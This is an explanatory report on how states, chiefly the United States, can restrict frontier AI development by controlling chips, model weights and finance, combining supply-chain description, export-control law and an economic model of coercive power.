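# Chips, model weights and finance as means of state control over frontier AI development

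## What goes into a frontier model, and what a state can withhold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Making one takes money, at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, a data centre with enough electricity to run them, and skilled staff. The product is a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which the developer can keep to itself or publish. Only a few companies make frontier models, nearly all American or Chinese, and none supplies itself with everything it needs.

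Because of that dependence, a state with authority over a supplier can forbid sales to another country and so slow or prevent AI development there, even where its laws would otherwise have little force. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how the United States restricted chips bound for China from October 2022, model weights in a short-lived rule of January 2025, and access to running models in June 2026. The US government has also restricted American investment in Chinese technology firms. Chips, weights and finance pose different problems for a state trying to withhold them, largely because they change hands in different forms.

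### One model, from money to customer

Building a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra, which the American developer OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, starts with money. Investors buy shares from the developer or lend to it, and the developer spends much of what it raises on compute, the computing capacity it needs to train and run models. Nvidia, whose chips trained Astra, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Some of this money returns to Nvidia, since OpenAI pays cloud companies, which in turn pay Nvidia.

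The chips are physical goods that someone has to manufacture, ship and install. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI work. Nvidia's chief executive gave the same number and added that the chips sit in racks of 72, which The Next Web calculates is about 1,400 racks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a supply chain in which a few firms dominate several key steps, including chip design and fabrication.

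The racks stand in Abilene, Texas, on a campus built by the data center company Crusoe. The site operates on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). This arrangement is normal for independent developers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. These developers are therefore buying computing time on other companies' machines. A customer in another country can buy the same service over a network, without any chip crossing a border.

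Then comes the training run. The chips pass text and other data through the model, measure how far its output falls short of a target, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the total is easy to estimate:

training compute = number of chips × operations each chip sustains per second × seconds of running

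As an illustration in round numbers, 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second for 90 days perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer buys nothing during the run except rented machine time. It supplies the data and its staff's know-how itself. That know-how is legally technology, and an employee who shares it with a foreign colleague may be exporting it.

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Astra is a closed model, which means OpenAI keeps the file and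 customers can use the model only through a service.

The last step is running the model for customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the ways to get access: paid ChatGPT plans, OpenAI's own programming interface, and the Microsoft and Amazon clouds. A customer sends a request, chips in a data center run the model on it (called inference), and the customer receives the output but not the weights. OpenAI can also give customers different levels of access. Axios reported that a limited set of organizations would get Astra first, and that only a small group of trusted testers would have its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

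How a government can restrict something depends on its form. Customs officers can stop a rack of chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists the properties that make this practical: large clusters are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers from physical hardware, officials can measure computing power, and few firms supply it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict because copying them costs almost nothing. A government has to act on weights before they leak or the developer publishes them. An order to a provider can end a service within hours, because the provider has to supply it again for each request. Payments pass through banks, which follow the law of the countries whose currencies they clear.

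### The size of the industry

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest run for which it gives a figure is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Astra's may well be larger, given the size of the Abilene cluster. The growth rate matters more to a government than the size of the largest run because, if that rate continues, a developer whose compute stays fixed falls behind the leaders by a factor of 25 in two years.

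Four American companies pay for much of the hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tabulates their guidance for capital spending in 2026, which by the end of October was about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January's guidance. It includes everything the companies build, even Amazon's warehouses, so it somewhat overstates spending on AI. Capital spending now exceeds what some of these businesses earn. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Developers without a wealthy parent company rely even more on outside investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Woodward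 and Rogoyski.

The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that the leading American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, an older chip that has become the usual yardstick.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
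| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for the top two overlap so much that their order is close to a guess. OpenAI's growth is better documented because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

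Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these five labs together use probably under half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI alone at 10 to 15%. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government can reach most of the world's capacity by regulating just these companies.

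The other leading developers are Chinese, and include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their best-known models are open-weight. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, which leaves every other state dependent on one of the two to some degree.

### The legal tools

Two American departments share the work. Commerce controls goods, software and technology; the Treasury controls investments and payments.

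An export licence is a permit that a seller needs before sending a controlled item to a particular destination or customer. Whether officials grant one depends largely on the policy they use to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from a refusal, and under case-by-case review they weigh each request on its facts. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

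The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that the American government considers a risk. Listing usually brings severe restrictions. For one batch of Chinese and other names, the Commerce Department required a licence for every item covered by its export regulations, with a presumption that applications would be denied, according to *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

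The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The German manufacturer Robert Bosch had no licence when it shipped about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates, which were on the Entity List. Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty, according to the Commerce Department's export bureau (*Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty*, 2026).

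A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that the law applies even if no equipment leaves the country. Permanent residents and naturalized citizens are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rule applies inside their own offices.

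Commerce can also avoid the slow process of publishing a rule by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified item. *Trade Compliance Flash*, from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD received such letters in April 2025 about chips for China. Anthropic received one on 12 June 2026 that required a licence before any foreign person, including one living in the United States, could use its two most advanced models.

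The Treasury can restrict access to money through outbound investment screening and blocking sanctions. Outbound investment screening bans some American investments in foreign technology firms and requires investors to notify the department of others. It began with the national emergency over critical technologies that President Biden declared in August 2023, according to WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024). Blocking sanctions go further by freezing a party's assets and forbidding dealings with it, which in practice cuts it off from payments in dollars. Blocked parties appear on the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, one of several government lists that exporters must check, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025).

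### Denial, delay and conditions

A government may use any of these tools for different aims, and people can easily mistake a control for a failure if they judge it by an aim the government never had.

Denial means that the target does not get the capability at all. The chip controls of October 2022 had nearly this aim. CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, following the analyst Greg Allen, describes them as intended to limit China's development in microelectronics for the foreseeable future, partly by cutting off the chips that supercomputing and AI require. Denial is hard to achieve because a single adequate substitute, however late, defeats it.

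A state that aims only to delay a rival accepts that the rival will eventually reach the same capability, but tries to get there first and keep its lead for as long as it can. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), which draws on interviews with officials, companies and academics about American export strategy, reports that advocates of tight control regard preserving a lead as justification enough. Their critics ask what the state would use the time for. Much of the disagreement comes from differing forecasts. If AI is about to produce abrupt breakthroughs, even a short lead could be decisive. If it spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, a year's head start on the newest model brings little benefit, and the loss of export markets may outweigh it.

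The third aim is to attach conditions to supply. The recipient might have to guard model weights against theft, report accidents, or drop a Chinese supplier. Winter-Levy cites the partnership between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. American officials endorsed the deal, which reportedly included security protocols, and G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. Similarly, the H200 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a third-party laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list remote users in China and several other countries. Conditions give a buyer a reason to comply only if it believes it will be supplied if it does and refused if it does not.

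All of this depends on leverage, which here means the harm a state can do to a target by refusing to supply it, compared with the harm the refusal does to the state itself. (Winter-Levy uses the same word for the strategy of bargaining over conditions.) Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) wrote in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*, a Congressional Research Service report, that controls may be ineffective where foreign sources exist and may also put American firms at a disadvantage. The size of each harm depends mostly on how many others can supply the item and how easily a buyer can switch to them.

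Withholding an input can also hurt the state that withholds it, and how much depends on the input. Chittum reported that Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. In a market that tight, a seller whom Washington stops from selling a chip to a Chinese buyer will probably find another buyer and lose little for now. By contrast, a measure against foreign users of models in June 2026 also cut off American customers. Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart, so it switched the two models off for everybody. It restored general access to the more widely used one on 1 July.

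Some of the disadvantages of withholding a technology also emerge years later. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The possibility of being refused access was enough to make Russia, China and even US allies in Europe build their own navigation systems, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the tens of billions of dollars.

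## How the number of suppliers and the ease of substitution set the strength of a control

A buyer who loses one supplier turns to the next best, so a refusal to sell does only as much harm as the difference between the two. Economists can express that difference in a short formula with two main terms. The coalition share is the part of a target's supply that comes from states willing to act together in refusing to sell to it. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a buyer can replace one supplier's version of an input with another's.

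### Dependence in trade and in networks

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, written in 1941–42 and published in 1945, the economist Albert Hirschman set out to explain how Germany had gained power over its smaller neighbours through ordinary trade. Both partners gain from trade, he argued, but one may gain far more and so have more to lose if it stops, which lets the other ask for concessions. He called this the influence effect and distinguished it from the supply effect, by which trade provides a country with goods it would need in a conflict. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in stockpiles of rare earths and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. He adds that international financial markets were inactive when Hirschman wrote but are now a major arena for economic pressure.

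Hirschman measured dependence with an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. The modern version, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of each partner's squared share of trade, so a country with one supplier scores 1 and a country with four equal suppliers scores 0.25. The index doesn't measure how easily the buyer could switch, which matters to a state planning an export control. It also gives the same score to three equal suppliers whether their governments are allies who would stop selling together or rivals who would compete for the lost business.

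Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, moved attention from pairs of trading partners to whole networks. Many networks grow unevenly because newcomers connect where others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the links. A state can watch what passes through a hub (the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off from it (the chokepoint effect) if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow the government to use it. Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more generally as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. A cloud company that rents AI chips to customers around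 the world is a hub in this sense, since it can see who its customers are and shut them out.

A chokepoint is an input that the target needs, that one state or coalition largely controls, and that has no close substitute. The degree of control and the closeness of substitutes both vary, and small differences in either can have big effects.

### What a threat is worth

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, compare two positions in which a target could find itself. If it accepts the demands of the state making the threat, it keeps access to every input. If it refuses, it avoids the cost of those demands but has to make do without the inputs that state controls. The authors define power as the gap between the two, before subtracting the cost of any demand:

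power = log(value with all inputs) − log(value without the controlled inputs)

The second value is the best the target can do after looking for replacements and rearranging its production. Power is therefore also an upper limit on what the other state can demand. If the target would lose 4% without an input, it will reject any demand that would make it lose more than that.

The simplest version of the loss comes from Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*:

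loss = (b / (s − 1)) × log(1 / (1 − W))

Here W is the share of the target's total spending that goes on the threatened inputs, s is the elasticity of substitution, and b measures returns to scale, meaning how fast output grows when the target uses more of everything. The 2026 paper sets b at 0.8. If the threatened inputs make up 10% of spending and s is 3, the loss is 0.4 × 0.105, or about 4.2%. If s is 6, the loss falls to 1.7%. Clayton and colleagues show that nearly the same expression covers foreign capital, payment systems and licensed technology, with one extra factor for the share of spending that goes on each.

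### Deriving the price rise

Economists usually describe a buyer who can mix several suppliers' versions of an input with a constant-elasticity function. "Constant" means that s stays the same however much the buyer has already switched. The cheapest way to obtain one unit of the mixture then costs

P = (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …)^(1/(1−s))

where p is the price of each supplier's version and a is a weight for how useful the buyer finds it. The number P is called a price index. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its own term in the brackets divided by the sum of all the terms.

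Now suppose that a coalition with a combined share w stops selling. Its versions become unavailable, which is the same as an infinite price, and as long as s is greater than 1 an infinite price makes a term zero. The coalition's terms made up a fraction w of the sum, so the sum shrinks to (1 − w) times what it was. The new index is

P′ = P × (1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

Clayton and colleagues build their estimates from this factor. They assume that the remaining suppliers charge the same as before. The buyer's costs rise because the remaining supplies are a worse fit, so the buyer needs more of them, or more work, to get the same result.

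The table gives the factor for several shares and elasticities. Clayton and colleagues use elasticities of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for the bundle of goods and other services. The elasticities in the other two columns are illustrative.

| Coalition share w | s = 1.78 | s = 3 | s = 6 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
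| 99% | about 370 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With s = 3, a coalition that controls half the supply makes the input 1.4 times as expensive, rising to 2.6 times at 85% and 4.5 times at 95%. If buyers can substitute easily (s = 10), even a coalition that controls 95% makes the input only 1.4 times as expensive. A dominant market share can therefore give a state little power if other versions of the input work nearly as well.

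The last few percent of control matter most because the price factor depends on the share of supply left uncontrolled, 1 − w, and each halving of that share multiplies the price by the same amount, which is 1.41 when s = 3. Going from no control to control of half the supply therefore raises the price by the same proportion as going from 90% to 95%. For a target, the first alternative supplier is by far the most valuable. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese alternative to Western financial services. Most of the loss of American power would come as the alternative's share grew from 1% to 10%, and further growth would matter progressively less. With s = 3, that first step cuts the price factor from 10 to 3.2.

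The new supplier does not gain the power that the coalition loses. If a supplier with a 10% share withdraws while everyone else keeps selling, the same formula gives a price rise of only about 5%. A medium-sized country can therefore make itself much safer from one great power without becoming dependent on another.

As s falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit. If s is 1 or less, the inputs are complements, and production stops when any one of them is missing, however small its share. For example, a data center with processors but no memory cannot operate.

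A higher price for foreign supplies also does less damage to a buyer that can make its own. Clayton and colleagues handle this with a second elasticity, t, between home and foreign versions, which they set at half of s because home products tend to be a poorer match. If the foreign share of the target's spending on the input is F, its overall cost rises by the factor

[1 − F + F × (1 − w)^((t−1)/(s−1))]^(−1/(t−1))

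If s = 3, t = 1.5 and a coalition controls 95% of foreign supply, the cost of the input rises to 4.5 times its original level for a target that imports all of it, triples for one that imports 80%, and rises by about 60% for one that imports 40%. The last factor is the input's share of the buyer's budget. AI chips are a small part of a national economy's spending but among the largest costs of a company that trains frontier models, so the same control can cripple the company while leaving the country's total output almost unchanged.

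### Why governments count for more than firms

The share w is counted by government, because one government can order every firm on its territory to stop selling on the same day. Ten exporters in one country therefore count as one supplier. Suppose five firms supply equal amounts of an input and s is 3. If all five are in one country, a single order closes the market. If they are in five countries and one government declines to join, w is 80% and the price rises by a factor of 2.2. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the five firms is 0.2 in both cases, because it is calculated from firms' market shares.

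Agreement among several governments is also fragile. If each government has a 90% chance of keeping a ban for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two governments and 59% with five. The temptation to abandon the ban grows as it tightens, because the target will pay the most for a supplier when every other supplier has cut it off.

Clayton and colleagues measure the power of the United States alone and of an "American Coalition" that also includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among others. They find the coalition much more powerful, partly because it supplies more and partly because it controls nearly all of the supply in finance. They suggest that persuading even a small financial centre outside the coalition, such as Singapore, to join would add considerably to that power.

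A state can sometimes threaten foreign suppliers into complying with its controls. The United States has pressed SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, to join financial sanctions, and the foreign direct product rule puts similar pressure on factories abroad. A count of foreign producers can therefore overstate how many independent sources a target has. A foreign factory is independent only if it can keep running without American parts, tools and software, or if its government is willing to protect it from the consequences of defying Washington.

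### Chains of necessary stages

Making an advanced chip takes many stages, including design, fabrication and packaging, and doing more of one cannot make up for missing another. The stages are complements, so the target's output is limited by the stage where it can meet the smallest share of its needs. Suppose suppliers outside the coalition could meet 40% of a country's needs in design, 15% in memory and 3% in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The country could then make only 3% of the chips it wants, and more design capacity would not raise that figure.

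When production depends on every stage in a chain, a coalition can block it by controlling just one stage nearly completely, while the target has to find or build an alternative at every stage that the coalition could close. Clayton and colleagues give the example of the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips. The threat to withhold them from China is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes. The Dutch government also has a say in whether to withhold them, so an ally, rather than the state leading the coalition, may hold a veto over the most tightly controlled stage.

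Control at an early stage of production works more slowly than control of the finished product. A factory that loses access to new machines can still use the ones it has, at least while it can maintain them. The loss therefore slows the factory's expansion first and reduces its existing output only later.

### Foreign availability in US law

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources. Under Commerce Department regulations, "foreign availability" exists when a non-US source can supply an item comparable in quality to the controlled one, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

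Each part of the test corresponds to part of the formula. Comparable quality relates to s, and sufficient quantity to 1 − w. The requirement that the item be available to the country concerned excludes products that exist only in a catalogue or that their makers would refuse to sell there. The regulations also allow the President to keep a control despite a foreign source, but the government is then to negotiate with that source's government to end the foreign supply. In the model, this is an attempt to raise w by enlarging the coalition.

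The legal test is cruder than the formula because it gives only a yes or no answer. With s = 3, a foreign source with 5% of the market may be too small to make a control "ineffective", yet it limits the target's costs, which previously had no limit. The test is also based mainly on what is available now. A control that passes this year may give a foreign producer the customers it needs to offer a comparable product a few years later.

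### How time weakens a control

A buyer has few options on the day a supply stops, because it has designed its products around particular components, trained its staff on particular software and signed contracts accordingly. It can change all of this within a few years, so s is higher in the long run than in the short run. At w = 95%, the price factor is 20 if s is 2, 4.5 if s is 3, and 2.1 if s is 5.

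The coalition's share usually falls as well, because higher prices give outsiders a reason to enter the market. If w drops to 85% while s reaches 5, the factor falls to 1.6. The target then pays 60% more instead of 20 times as much, even though the control is still in place.

Clayton and colleagues intend their estimates for the medium run, after buyers have had time to look for substitutes. They leave out the time needed to build new capacity, which is several years for a chip factory. Their formula can therefore understate the harm in the first months and overstate it once new factories open.

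Economies of scale speed up the erosion of a control. In the model, a domestic alternative becomes more productive as more domestic firms use it. For example, programmers write software for a widely used chip, and that software attracts more buyers. The domestic version cannot build up users while the foreign product is freely available, but a ban gives it a captive market. A dominant supplier therefore has a reason to keep selling, even at low prices, so that customers never develop an alternative.

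Governments can also prepare for a ban in advance. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues argue that this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They also used language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing research and development at home. This is better evidence of effort than of success, since companies describe their spending and plans more reliably than they predict their results.

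In the basic version of the 2026 theory, every country's best preparation is to subsidise its own alternative and abandon the dominant supplier's system altogether, which leaves all of them poorer than if nobody had made threats. That result depends on simplified assumptions, and the paper calls it stark. But it leads to the advice that a dominant state may keep more power by committing to use less of it, because customers who expect few demands have less reason to pay for independence.

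### Chips, weights and money

In the formula, suppliers sell an input in limited amounts, and buyers can tell one supplier's version from another's. Chips fit this description well, but model weights and money do not.

Only one user can hold a chip at a time. If a smuggler gets 1,000 chips past a control, the target gains only those 1,000 chips, so a control that stops 95% of the supply still has most of its intended effect. The holder can rent a chip out over a network, but while one renter is using it, nobody else can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four properties of compute, each of which supports a different part of the calculation: concentration, excludability, detectability and quantifiability. Concentration makes a high w possible with few governments. Excludability allows a seller to keep chips from a buyer it has refused. Detectability allows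 officials to find out whether a banned buyer has built a large cluster anyway, and quantifiability allows them to write a rule with a threshold and estimate how much has leaked through.

Sastry and colleagues also describe limits to controlling AI through compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a fixed quantity of chips can produce more capable models every year. Some dangerous models may need little compute to begin with. Good engineers are therefore a partial substitute for chips, and s in the formula should include what they can do.

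Partial enforcement does very little to protect model weights, because they cost almost nothing to copy and a single leak gives the target the whole model. If a control stops 99 attempts to copy a model's weights but misses one, it has failed for that model, though it may still protect the next.

A control on model weights is weaker when more independent developers have a model good enough for the purpose and might release it. Market share is the wrong measure here because developers who publish a model for free receive no payment for the file, so they may have a tiny share of spending while offering a nearly complete substitute for a paid product. Suppose that each developer has a 10% chance of publishing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. Each additional government that would have to forbid publication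 also weakens the control.

Money is interchangeable. A developer can buy the same chips with a dollar from Abu Dhabi as with a dollar from California, so the elasticity of substitution, s, is extremely high. Even if a coalition provided 95% of a company's funds, with s = 50 its withdrawal would raise the cost of funding by only about 6%. The withdrawal can still hurt the company if the remaining investors do not have enough to lend. Some investors also bring advice, contacts or a controlling stake, which are harder to replace than their cash.

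Payment services are hard to replace because payment networks work best when everyone uses the same one. Clayton and colleagues estimate a low elasticity of substitution for financial services such as payments, settlement and insurance, and they say explicitly that they are not studying bans on particular investments. Their figures for American dominance in finance are therefore not evidence that a ban on buying shares in Chinese AI companies would be powerful.

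### What the model leaves out

The price formula assumes a small buyer. When a small country loses one supplier, it can turn to the others without affecting what they charge. China is too large for that in many markets. If it had to buy all its advanced chips from the suppliers that make the remaining few percent of world supply, its demand would quickly exceed what their factories can produce, and prices would rise well beyond the figures in the table. But a large country can also make more for itself and offer a new producer a large home market.

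In the 2026 model, only one country makes threats, but real targets retaliate. China, for example, has threatened to restrict the rare earths that many manufacturers need. The formula also leaves out what the sender loses when its own companies give up sales. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, include this loss by defining power as the capacity to harm another country more than oneself. They simulated the end of all trade between each pair of 80 economies (3,160 pairs) and compared the losses. In the median pair, one country's loss was more than four times the other's. In the simulation, the United States was more powerful than all 79 of its partners, including China, and China was more powerful than all of its partners except the United States.

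These results are for a complete break in trade, so they cannot be used to predict the effect of a ban on one product. They also describe the short run. Bhattathiripad and Veetil hold prices fixed, treat inputs as complements, and let buyers who lose a supplier seek more only from the sellers they already use. They assume that a small share of the banned trade continues because, as they note, no sanction stops all of it. Much of the American advantage comes from having a larger economy, of which the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction.

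Resolve is harder to quantify. A target gives in to a threat only if it believes the other side will carry it out, which would hurt both. If the target puts that chance at one half, it will concede up to about 2.1% to avoid a threatened loss of 4.2%. Clayton and colleagues note that a state that makes many threats has a reason to follow through even when doing so hurts it, because backing down once would encourage later targets to refuse. A government will find it harder to convince a target that it will enforce a ban if its own chip companies are lobbying against the ban and it has relaxed similar ones before. This uncertainty matters most to a state that wants to attach conditions to supply. A state that wants to deny or delay access has to stop the sales anyway, so the target's belief in its resolve mainly affects how early the target starts to prepare.

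## Who can stop the supply of advanced chips

Companies in several countries contribute to every advanced AI chip. American firms lead in design, design software and much of the factory equipment. A Dutch firm leads in lithography, a Taiwanese firm in fabrication and packaging, and two South Korean firms in memory. The United States can stop most of the supply to China only because foreign companies follow its rules or their governments have adopted similar ones.

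### The stages and their producers

Engineers at Nvidia and its rivals design processors with specialised software. The software turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. A Chinese firm that lost access to the software could use an old copy for a while. But the software has to match each factory's latest manufacturing process, so a copy without updates gradually becomes less useful.

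A factory prints the layout onto silicon wafers with light. For the finest patterns, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes, as the German investor site aktiencheck.de notes in *ASML Aktie* (2026). Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and mirrors direct the resulting 13.5-nanometre light onto the wafer. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

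Chinese factories rely on older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres through a film of water. By exposing the same layer several times, a factory can print finer patterns than one exposure allows, but this takes more machine time per wafer and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, widely uses ASML and Nikon immersion machines on its 7-nanometre lines (smaller numbers mean newer generations of chip), according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch material away and inspect the result.

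High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, an AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Advanced packaging mounts the processor and memory on a shared base and links them through thousands of very short connections.

The shares in this table are rounded market estimates.

| Stage and purpose | Main producers outside China | Share | Nearest Chinese substitute |
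|---|---|---|---|
| Processor design: sets what the chip can do | Several, led by Nvidia, AMD and Google (US) | Nvidia more than half of AI computing power, 2025 | Huawei's Ascend chips: on sale, slower than Nvidia's best, 2025 |
| Design software: produces and checks the layout | 3: Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (US arm of a German group) | About 75% together, 2024 | Empyrean: strong in analog chips, gaps for advanced processors, 2025 |
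| EUV lithography: prints the finest patterns | 1: ASML (Netherlands) | 100%, 2026 | A prototype in Shenzhen: reportedly produced EUV light but no working chips by December 2025 |
| Immersion DUV lithography: prints most other fine layers | 2: ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | ASML over 90%, 2024 | SMEE's SSA/800-10W: no confirmed use in production, spring 2026 |
| Other equipment: deposits, etches, inspects | 4 large firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | With ASML, about 70% of all equipment sales, 2024 | Naura and AMEC: competitive in many etching and deposition steps; Chinese inspection tools lag, 2025 |
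| Leading-edge fabrication: makes the processor | 3: TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC about 90% at the leading edge and 70% of all contract chipmaking, 2025 | SMIC: 7 nm since 2022, roughly 5 nm in late 2025, at higher cost |
| HBM: feeds data to the processor | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 62%, 17% and 21%, mid-2025 | CXMT: HBM3 samples reported in 2025, two generations behind HBM4 |
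| Advanced packaging: joins processor and memory | Several, led by TSMC and ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (US) | TSMC most AI processors, 2025 | JCET, Tongfu and SJ Semiconductor: the smallest gap after design, 2025 |

The effect of a ban on memory sales depends heavily on which suppliers join it. If only Micron stopped selling, the price formula with s = 3 gives a price rise of about 12%. If the two South Korean firms stopped as well, Chinese buyers would have only CXMT and their own stockpiles. In lithography, the most concentrated stage, the United States has no leading-edge producer, so its direct share is zero. Its influence there depends on the American parts in Dutch machines and on Dutch politics.

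### How US law reaches foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It has several versions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each applies only to particular combinations of items, destinations, users and uses. The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, included one version for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. Nearly every advanced chip factory in the world has machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the rule can reach nearly every advanced chip.

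Under an older test, a foreign product on its way to China normally comes under US rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cut that threshold to zero for one class of immersion lithography machine, so that a single controlled American part was enough. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. This gave the Dutch government a reason to regulate the machines itself, which it began doing in September 2024. ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over licensing of two models, the 1970i and 1980i, from the US, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published by the partisan newsletter Amuse on X. The newsletter cites the episode as proof that flexible pressure works.

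The October 2023 rule also added more types of equipment and extended the controls to Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Companies had told Commerce that acting without allies would backfire, since foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts and Chinese customers would buy from them instead. Commerce replied that it was still seeking agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate export controls, but that the danger was too urgent to wait. Commerce also eased its limits on Americans who work for companies from close allies, so an American engineer could do work for an allied toolmaker that would be barred at an American one.

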